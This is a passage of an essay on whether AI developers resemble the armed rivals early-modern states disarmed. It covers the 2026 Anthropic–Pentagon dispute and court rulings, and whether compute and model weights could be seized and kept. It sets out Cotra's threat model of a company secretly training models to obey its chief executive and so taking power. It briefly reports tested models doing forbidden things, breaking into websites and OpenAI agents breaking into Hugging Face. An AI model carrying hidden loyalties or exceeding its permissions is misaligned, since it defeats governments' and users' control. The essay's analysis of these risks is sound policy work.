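North and Weingast argue that the settlement made the government's promises credible because the government could no longer change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, which represented the owners of wealth. In their view, Parliament did not prey on wealth as the king had because only the Crown could propose spending and the courts were independent of both. Their main evidence is how much the government could borrow and at what interest rate.

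| Year | Spending (£ million) | Debt (£ million) | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6–30%, short-term only |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 5% (1721) |
| 1740 | 6.2 | 47.4 | 3% (1739) |

The government's debt rose from 2–3% of national income in 1688 to about 40% in 1697. Its first long-term loans, in 1693 and early 1694, carried 14% interest. North and Weingast reason that if a borrower seeks far more money and still pays a lower rate, lenders must think the risk has fallen.

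Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, dispute this. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of war and instability, and moved with Dutch rates. They also found that Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, shows that the rate the city government of London paid on its loans fell steadily before the revolution, and by about 1680 had reached 4%, the same as in Amsterdam. London and Amsterdam rates diverged after 1688 and did not meet again until the 1730s. However, the city stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt in 1683, so its low rate did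 not prove that lending to it was safe.

Stasavage accepts that the new institutions helped but thinks that lenders also watched which party controlled them. Most members of Parliament were landowners, who could have cut their own taxes by defaulting. The Whigs supported repayment because their landowners had allied with the financiers, who backed them on religion, the succession and war with France. When the rival Tories took office in 1710, Bank of England shares fell by 20% in a few months and the government paid more for its loans. In 1711 the Tories forced holders of short-term navy debt to exchange it for shares in the new South Sea Company. Stasavage estimates from a small number of loans that rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when they controlled neither. *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt* notes that North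 and Weingast had also mentioned a "commercially minded ruling Whig coalition".

Other historians credit earlier reforms. Patrick O'Brien and Stephan Epstein argue that England acquired its modern tax system during the Civil War and the Restoration. Epstein sees the fall in interest rates after 1700 as England belatedly catching up with continental states, some of them absolute monarchies, that already had long-term public debts.

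Cox gives the best reply to these objections. A lender who distrusts a king is unwise to charge him more, because a larger debt makes default more tempting. Raising the interest rate to 30% would increase what the king in the example saves by defaulting from 108 to 130. The lender is safer lending him less, and for a shorter time, so the amount borrowed is a better measure of trust than the rate. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but it had £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. The rates also look better once Cox separates the two kinds of loan, since long-term rates fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699.

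Despite the earlier reforms, tax receipts drifted downwards between 1665 and 1685, averaging £1.53 million a year. They then doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. England had the machinery to collect more, but Parliament was unwilling to fund a king it could not control. War explains only part of the increase, because Parliament authorised loans worth 46% of the Crown's income in the peaceful years 1699–1700, compared with about 5% before the revolution.

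Cox defends a narrower version of the original thesis, in which the Stuarts mainly threatened Parliament's powers, not private property in general. North and Weingast think the threat to depose a bad king helped sustain the settlement, but Cox thinks deposing a king was so dangerous that Parliament relied instead on its control of money and the dismissal of ministers. Stasavage's objection still holds, because a parliament full of Tories could make lenders nervous under the same constitution.

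### A stronger state after the limits

The settlement made the English state much more powerful. According to Brewer, the army averaged about 76,000 men during the war of 1689–1697 and about 93,000 between 1702 and 1713, two or three times as many as James II had.

England's taxes and armed forces grew most after Parliament had bound the king, partly because its members now controlled how he spent the money. This order differs from Premise 3, in which rights come last. James II is the closest English example of a ruler who had a monopoly on armed force without these limits, and he used his position to try to pack Parliament.

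His subjects relied on military help rather than bargaining to remove him from that position. They needed English commanders willing to desert and a foreign prince with his own army, and they were lucky to get both. A storm had driven William's fleet back to port when it first set out in October 1688.

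## Whether AI developers are rival armed powers

Every rival that European rulers disarmed had soldiers, warships or fortified walls, but AI developers have none of these. According to premise 4, the developers are still comparable to those rivals because frontier AI is becoming a decisive means of force and several companies hold it. Most of the writers who argued this in 2026 were reacting to the quarrel between Anthropic and the US Department of War.

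### The case for treating developers as rivals

Ben Thompson's *Anthropic and Alignment* compares AI with nuclear weapons, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had done himself. Thompson notes that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons (quoted in Gruber 2026). If a private company had built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, he argues, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. To the extent that AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, he sees Amodei as building a power base that could rival the armed forces. He concludes that either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and lets Congress and the president decide how its models are used, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Sharp and Thompson's summary of the essay for Stratechery's readers calls Anthropic's concerns legitimate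 but its position "intolerable".

Thompson combines two arguments. The democratic one is that voters elect the president but have no control over Amodei. The other concerns what a state will tolerate, and it applies equally to a dictatorship. Noah Smith makes the second kind of argument when he predicts that every state will try to seize control of frontier AI. He adds in Noahpinion that if one company alone controlled superhuman AI, its chief executive would become "Emperor of Earth", so developers must either submit to the nation-state or try to overthrow it. Smith may well be right, but only the democratic argument gives citizens a reason to want the government to win.

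The democratic argument is weaker when the elected legislature takes no part. Gruber, a technology blogger, complained that Congress was missing from the affair, including from the renaming of the Department of War, which only Congress can make legal. He was not defending Anthropic. Another journalist, Nilay Patel, had called Thompson's essay a case for fascism, but Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations.

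Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, objected to the government's methods. In excerpts reprinted by Noahpinion, he grants that private firms probably shouldn't set policy for the military and that the military probably shouldn't accept such terms, though two administrations had accepted them. He wrote that the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why. Instead, the department turned to a penalty meant for companies controlled by foreign adversaries. Ball took this as a message to every investor that a firm must do business on the government's terms or lose its business, which leaves little of private property. Earlier European kings treated their nobles in much the same way, and some continued to do so for as long as they ruled.

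Smith's second argument is about users. AI agents can now carry out long tasks, so an angry teenager who defeated an agent's safeguards might have it order a lethal virus from a laboratory. Smith notes that governments allow cars, which can also kill, because banning them would wreck the economy. He suspects that agents remain unregulated mainly because nobody has yet committed an atrocity with one. This argument supports controlling who may use powerful agents and for what, but not putting them all under one owner.

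Adam Thierer's objection to government control, in which he treats AI as the latest in a series of general technologies, is strongest here. Taking over cannon foundries gave a state little beyond the means to make weapons, but taking over frontier AI would also give it a tool that people use for writing, medicine and programming. Smith concedes how much that would matter by comparing AI with cars.

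Spencer Ackerman, who is on the left, demands that the government confiscate AI companies. From the right, Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned that an industry that takes people's office jobs and also refuses to help the military is inviting nationalisation. Ackerman wants to take AI away from oligarchs because he distrusts them, but he still needs a reason to trust the officials who would receive it.

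### How a lead of months could become decisive

Unlike Thompson and Smith, Cotra explains how a company without an army could defeat a government that has one. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, as the police need cars to catch criminals who drive. The leading companies' models are now close enough in capability that a customer can replace one with another. That could change if AI greatly accelerates AI research, because a lead of the same number of months would then mean a much larger difference in capability.

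Suppose one developer is three months ahead, and every developer's systems double in capability, on some measure, every four months. The leader's advantage is then:

2^(3 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.7 times.

If AI takes over the research and the doubling time falls to half a month, the same three months are worth:

2^(3 ÷ 0.5) = 64 times.

The figures are invented, and they assume the followers speed up in the same way three months later. A follower could close the gap sooner by copying the leader's weights. The power over people that a 64-fold advantage would bring is also uncertain, because it depends on which tasks the better system can do and how well the weaker ones can defend against it.

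Cotra describes two ways the leading company could use its advantage. It could sell the system to the police and the military, who would come to depend on it. If the company had secretly trained the system to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep the system to itself and use it to design weapons that threaten the US military. The company would start as a supplier in the first case and a laboratory in the second, so the government might not recognize it as a rival until late.

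Her remedies leave the developers in private hands. The first would make companies sell any model they use internally, so no company could be far ahead of what others can buy. The second would make them train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop anyone from secretly training a model to do otherwise. An outside body would have to check that companies complied with both. The first remedy conflicts with Smith's worry about the angry teenager, because it would put the most dangerous models on sale. Cotra also considered keeping several companies equally advanced, but she thinks this is hard to arrange and that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work.

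At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was deliberately slowing down. According to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* (Dima, 2026), each new model will get six extra weeks of calibration before large-scale training, at least until January. With the figures above, six weeks would set a developer back by a factor of about 1.3 at the slower rate of progress and 8 at the faster one. A company that can be this cautious now might not be able to during the period Cotra is worried about.

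### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

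In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met him on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that his other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as too important to do without, which contradicted the first threat's premise that it was too dangerous to buy.

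Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, though Anthropic had to keep serving the department for up to six months. On 4 March the company received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum justified the decision, had emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and written that they were "very close".

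Michael declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. This is the department's best evidence that Anthropic wanted more than an ordinary supplier's rights, since a general who had to call the company during an operation would depend on its permission. But the exception would have been for something the contract prohibited, and Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic claimed a right to withhold its product from certain uses, but no right to use force itself.

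### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin (2026), the federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her as writing that if the Pentagon really feared for national security, it "could just stop using Claude".

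On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. The statute at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin found that officials had instead punished the company for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But a model does not change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot access it. To replace it, the company has to train a new model, which the department tests before using. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes her finding that Anthropic could have corrected this misunderstanding if anyone had asked it first.

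The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse tasks the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law depends on what a company does, not why. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic has petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling turns a statute about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor.

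The rulings disagree more about the law than about the technology. Anthropic has no control over a model it has delivered, but during training it can influence what the model will refuse to do. A cannon founder could refuse to sell to a king, but he could not make a cannon that would not fire at certain targets. Influence over refusals makes a developer somewhat more like a military contractor, whose soldiers might not follow every order from the ruler who paid for them. It also makes the department's worry reasonable, even if its officials acted for other reasons.

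Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials replied in October that the appeals ruling lets any administration punish a company that falls out of favour. Both can be right, because a government may need suppliers who do not attach conditions and may also abuse the power to punish those who do.

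The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. On 20 November, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

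So far neither of Thompson's two options has come about. Anthropic did not submit, and on 19 November it listed its shares at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The government moved away from Anthropic's models, though not immediately. The Week cites a report that Claude was so deeply embedded in military systems that the Pentagon kept using it in the bombing of Iran. By September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

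Hegseth could do without Anthropic because he had other vendors. If the leading developers had merged, as in one of the plans Altman described, he would have had to accept the merged company's terms or seize it. He still faced some conditions despite this competition. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

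### Other federal measures in 2026

The four methods that kings used on their nobles also help to sort what the US government did, or threatened to do, to developers.

| Method | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | Ban on all dealings between military contractors and Anthropic | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Buy | Military contracts | Several developers accepted them, with conditions |
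| License | Testing under Executive Order 14409; the White House accord | Both voluntary |
| Absorb | Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Not carried out |

Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic belongs under "destroy" because it could have cut the company off from its suppliers of chips and data centres. The designation that the appeals court upheld is much narrower and closer to a king declining to hire a captain, because it keeps Claude out of the department's work but lets contractors use it for other customers.

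Real licensing would let the government withdraw a developer's permission, which neither measure in that row does. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, lets developers volunteer for testing by the National Security Agency. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". Anthropic signed it four days after losing in the appeals court. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new Super Intelligence Force, but the appointment alone does not take anything from a developer.

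Export restrictions do not fit the table, because they apply to foreigners. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China to make it harder for Chinese developers to acquire the means to develop advanced AI. Many early modern kings similarly tried to keep guns from one another, but none had to disarm his own dukes that way.

These measures are mild compared with those of Richelieu or even Henry VII. The government used its harshest method against one company, and a court stopped it. American officials also kept negotiating over contract wording, which they would probably not have done if they had believed a developer was forming a private army. This is some evidence that they did not yet regard developers as armed rivals, despite what they wrote on social media.

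### Developers beside the older rivals

The table compares AI developers with the four kinds of armed power that European rulers dealt with.

| | Arms | Territory | Revenue | Legal claim to force | Dependence on the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords | Castles and retinues | Their estates | Rents and dues | Custom, later royal licence | Moderate: offices and favour |
| Contractors | Regiments | Usually none | Rulers' pay, contributions, plunder | Commission | High: only the ruler could repay them |
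| Privateers | Armed ships | None | Captured ships and cargo | Letter of marque | High: prize courts |
| East India Company | More than 200,000 Indian soldiers in 1857 | Much of India | Trade, then taxes | Charter | High: loans, navy, renewal of the charter |
| AI developers | No troops; models with military uses | None | Customers and investors | None | High: courts, property rights, permission to operate |

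AI developers most resemble the military contractors. Both sell a government something it cannot easily produce itself, and both can become hard to replace. But developers have no soldiers to use against the government. Wallenstein's officers could have marched on Vienna, while Dario Amodei's employees at Anthropic mostly write software, in buildings the local police can enter.

Developers also depend on one another in ways that lords did not. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029 for computing capacity from a subsidiary of SpaceX, whose Grok model competes with Claude. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that after the first few months of 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A state that wanted to weaken such a company could put pressure on its supplier.

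The comparison with the East India Company deserves more attention than the others, because the Company was also a business with private shareholders, and it grew into something its government had not intended. It was founded to trade in pepper and cloth, but became a territorial power through the taxes of Bengal and the army they paid for. By that measure, an AI developer would become a rival armed power when it had income that no customer could refuse to pay and a force that obeyed it. Frontier AI might eventually provide both, if every business had to buy from one supplier and that supplier's systems ran policing and defence.

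AI developers are less like the Company in their legal powers and their distance from government. The Company had a royal licence to make war and fought thousands of miles from London. No government has given a developer such a licence, and Anthropic's offices and many of its rented chips are in the United States, within immediate reach of American courts. However, a developer's software can act abroad in seconds, which may give the developer an advantage similar to the one the Company got from distance.

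Money may be the closest parallel, since the Company's need for a loan gave Parliament its first real control. Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, but disclosed commitments of about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure:

900.9 ÷ 81.3 ≈ 11.

The developer therefore has to earn or borrow far more than investors have just given it. If sales fell short, the government could demand control in exchange for help, as Parliament did in 1773. Absorbing a developer this way would be gentler than Ackerman's confiscation, and probably more likely.

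### Dangerous capability without an army

Some AI models are already dangerous. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the level in its safety framework for the most serious cyber capabilities. In May, Michael had called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it was skilled at finding and repairing software weaknesses. Freedom Bunker reports that remark alongside his insistence that Anthropic is a security risk.

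OpenAI's own rating describes what a model could do in the wrong hands. It is good evidence for the "becoming" in premise 4, but it does not mean that OpenAI has an army. A cyberattack can shut down a power station or steal plans, but it cannot occupy territory, collect taxes or arrest people. A ruler disarmed a duke because the duke could do all three in his own county. Cotra's company would need robots, drones or obedient officials to do them anywhere.

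An armed power also has to control its own weapons. According to Dima, OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported since July 2026 that models in testing did things their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden, and some broke into websites. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons on the grounds that it was not reliable enough. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box". The judges and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions, but both were describing a weapon that might not do as it was told. Such a model can do great harm, but its owner could not count on it to win a war.

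Premise 4 is therefore half established. Several developers have frontier AI, and it is getting more dangerous, but these developers are suppliers whom the state can sue, replace and, if necessary, arrest. The premise would become much stronger if one developer got so far ahead that other systems could not defend against its AI, or if the armed forces came to depend on a model they could not replace. A government can watch for both without first taking over the industry.

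### Selling protection from one's own product

Cotra imagines a future in which people must "rely entirely on *Claude*" to protect themselves from Claude. By Tilly's test, a protector is a racketeer to the extent that he creates the danger he charges to remove. A milder version of this already exists. Anthropic built Mythos, the model that made it so urgent for organisations to find weaknesses in their software before attackers do, and in April 2026 the company announced Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to find them.

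Anthropic passes the test reasonably well for now. Its main rivals are only months behind, so attackers would probably have had similar tools before long whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic gave defenders a head start, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that it spent substantial resources on securing critical software without charging national security customers. A buyer who thinks Anthropic charges too much can go to OpenAI or Google. But each developer can say that the others would have created the danger anyway, and together they created it, like two kings who arm against each other.

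These defences would fail if one company were far ahead, because only that company could have produced the danger, and people would have no competitors' prices from which to judge what protection should cost. Even if its chief executive meant well, the company would be charging people for safety from a system that only it had.

A government that took over every American developer would have part of this problem, since it would own the systems its citizens most needed protection from. It would not be purely a racketeer, because some of the danger would come from abroad. Anthropic estimates that the large Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind it.

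## Whether AI capability can be taken away and kept away

According to the first half of premise 5, the conditions that let European rulers disarm their rivals also hold for AI. A king could see a castle and send soldiers to pull it down, and the owner could not secretly rebuild it. Retinues were harder to suppress, because a lord who had settled his fine could recruit again, as Lord Bergavenny seems to have done by 1516. Some of the things an AI developer needs are harder to rebuild secretly, like castles, while others are easier to replace, like retinues.

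| Component | Can a government see it? | Can it reach it? | Can it seize it? | Is it slow to rebuild? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Yes | Yes, in its own territory | Yes | Yes, while chips are scarce |
| Small groups of chips | Often not | Only if it finds them | Yes | Depends on controls on chip sales |
| A developer's private weights | Not every copy | Yes, if the developer is at home | It can take a copy | Slow to train again, quick to copy |
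| Methods | Only published ones | It can reach staff who stay | No | No |
| Open weights | Yes | Copies are in many countries | No | No |

### Data centres and chips

The largest data centres are at least as easy to spot as castles. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, puts three American sites at the top in November. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle has about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for computing, Colossus 2 has 946 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene has 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI finds these sites using building permits, company announcements and satellite images, and sometimes estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. It reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. A government that could demand electricity records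 and send inspectors would find and measure the sites more reliably.

The American government could occupy all three sites, and a developer that lost one would struggle to replace it. A new site takes up to two years to build and needs a very large number of advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the best chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The government can put pressure on both companies, but unlike a king demolishing a castle, it depends on other governments to make that pressure work.

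Smaller data centres are harder to police because they are harder to find, and together they can add up to a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September 2026 its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. Some of the rest is in data centres below about 100 MW.

### Weights, methods and researchers

A government can order a developer to hand over its weights, but it cannot be sure that nobody has kept a copy. Its own copy also loses value quickly. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, calls a seized model a "depreciating asset" because competitors would have something better within a quarter and hobbyists might be running something as good at home within a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives this some support. It found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer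 hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less.

To keep its lead, the government would need the people who train the next model. jhallard argues that the most valuable knowledge is tacit, so researchers have never written it down and nobody can seize and transfer it. A government that replaced the chief executive still could not make researchers work hard. In jhallard's imagined takeover of Anthropic, senior staff leave, the remaining teams slow down, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. This scenario may soon be out of date because developers are trying to automate their own research. jhallard concedes that a laboratory run by a few executives and many AI systems would be much easier to control.

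Tacit knowledge also makes it harder for outsiders to copy a developer, but it does not stop them for long. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other developers released their own within months. Researchers carry methods with them when they change jobs, and rivals can often reconstruct a method once they know it works.

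Rivals can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which developers loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A monopolist that sold access to its best model would therefore help others catch up. It could slow them down by keeping the model to itself, but then the public couldn't use it.

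Compute still matters more than any of these shortcuts. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up such a difference, because large developers can also borrow ideas and can run far more experiments. The importance of compute is the best technical argument for applying the precedent to AI, because compute is also the easiest component to find and seize.

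### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of their models. Epoch AI reported in May that, since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many capability tests. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and by eight to ten when they are private. This may be because developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. The paper also finds that the gap has been growing since January 2025. The estimate of eight to ten months may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose set-up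 can make the models perform worse. Even so, four months probably underestimates the lag in practical work.

The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models appears to have narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

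A government could ban future releases of open models, but it could not recall earlier ones. AISI notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. GLM-5.3 is already useful to attackers. Researchers at Epoch AI used it to create working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders use these models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

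### How long a seizure would last

Suppose a government seizes the large data centres and leaves everybody else with a tenth of the compute that today's best model required. Its rivals cannot train an equal model now. But better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of f each year, the time until a tenth is enough is:

1 ÷ log₁₀(f) years.

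The time until a hundredth is enough is twice as long.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until a tenth is enough | Until a hundredth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply a fall of roughly 3- to 4-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives much faster rates. It measures how quickly the resources needed to match an existing capability fall, which is the right quantity for judging a seizure. Its headline figure is 60-fold, but averaging the same data differently gives 16-fold. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's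 *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

A tenth of New Carlisle's power is about 104 MW, close to the size at which Epoch AI starts to have trouble finding sites. If a training run filled New Carlisle today, an equivalent run would fit into a building that outsiders might miss within about two years, even at the slowest rate in the table. Better chips shorten the wait. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, while its power has doubled only every ten. Computing per watt at these sites has therefore grown each year by a factor of about:

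2^(12 ÷ 7) ÷ 2^(12 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.4.

Combined with a 3-fold gain from methods, that makes 4.3-fold a year, and the 2.1 years become 1.6.

These gains may be smaller for people with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers adopted a new design, the transformer, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. People with a hidden cluster might then have to wait longer than the table suggests, though the argument relies partly on extrapolating from small experiments.

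Even if the compute needed to train a given capability falls only 3-fold a year, a government has to cut its limit on training compute by two-thirds annually to keep banning that capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the authority must watch a growing share of the world's compute, or start with a large share. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. That may be far off. Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, and reducing the compute needed from that level to a single H100 would take nearly 13 years at 3-fold a year, or a little over three years at 60-fold, if that rate could last.

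A government that wanted to keep AI capability away from everyone else would have to go on searching ever smaller buildings, and most of the people it inspected would have nothing to do with frontier AI. Henry VII's pursuit of illegal retainers, which used informers and questioning under oath, is a closer precedent for this than Richelieu's demolition of castles, since Richelieu had to demolish each castle only once.

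### A lasting lead instead of exclusive possession

An advocate of an AI monopoly can reply that no king ever collected every sword. He needed an army that could beat any combination of his subjects, and the authority may similarly need only a lead that lasts. Suppose methods improve 3-fold a year and its largest data centre keeps growing at the recent record rate. After 2.1 years, or about 25 months, its computing capacity has increased by a factor of:

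2^(25 ÷ 7) ≈ 12.

Each unit of compute also achieves ten times as much as before, so the authority can train with the equivalent of 120 times its original compute. A rival with a fixed tenth of that original compute has only just reached the authority's starting point. By this measure, the gap has widened from 10-fold to 120-fold, although the rival has become much more capable.

The government's lead would help most in a contest between armed forces, where the stronger side can defeat the weaker. It would help less against someone who wants to release a virus, because a model that can design one is dangerous even if the government has a better model. The government's AI would have to detect or block the attack, and for some attacks defence may be much harder than offence. Noah Smith's angry teenager needs only a certain level of capability, and the figures above suggest how soon that level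 might become cheap.

The authority would also have to keep building. Some people want an AI monopoly so that its holder can slow down and work on safety without fear of competitors. But if the authority slowed down, the factor of 12 would shrink as rivals started to catch up, and it would need the permanent search for hidden clusters after all. jhallard fears that a state-backed champion would lose ground unintentionally once it had no domestic competitors to push it.

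### A monopoly in one country

An American AI monopoly would stop at the border, as the kings' monopolies on force did, and the strongest foreign developers are not far behind. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

China's developers are short of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and 170 MW of power. That is 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity and 18% of its power. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans a site of roughly one gigawatt, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports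 that the plan involves at least 160,000 Huawei chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

The United States cannot seize these sites without a war, but its export controls can slow their growth. Huawei lacks the fast memory that AI chips require. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would have 11 times as much and match Nvidia's total. But each gigabyte would support only a ninth of the compute:

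(11 ÷ 11) × (1 ÷ 9) ≈ 11% of Nvidia's output.

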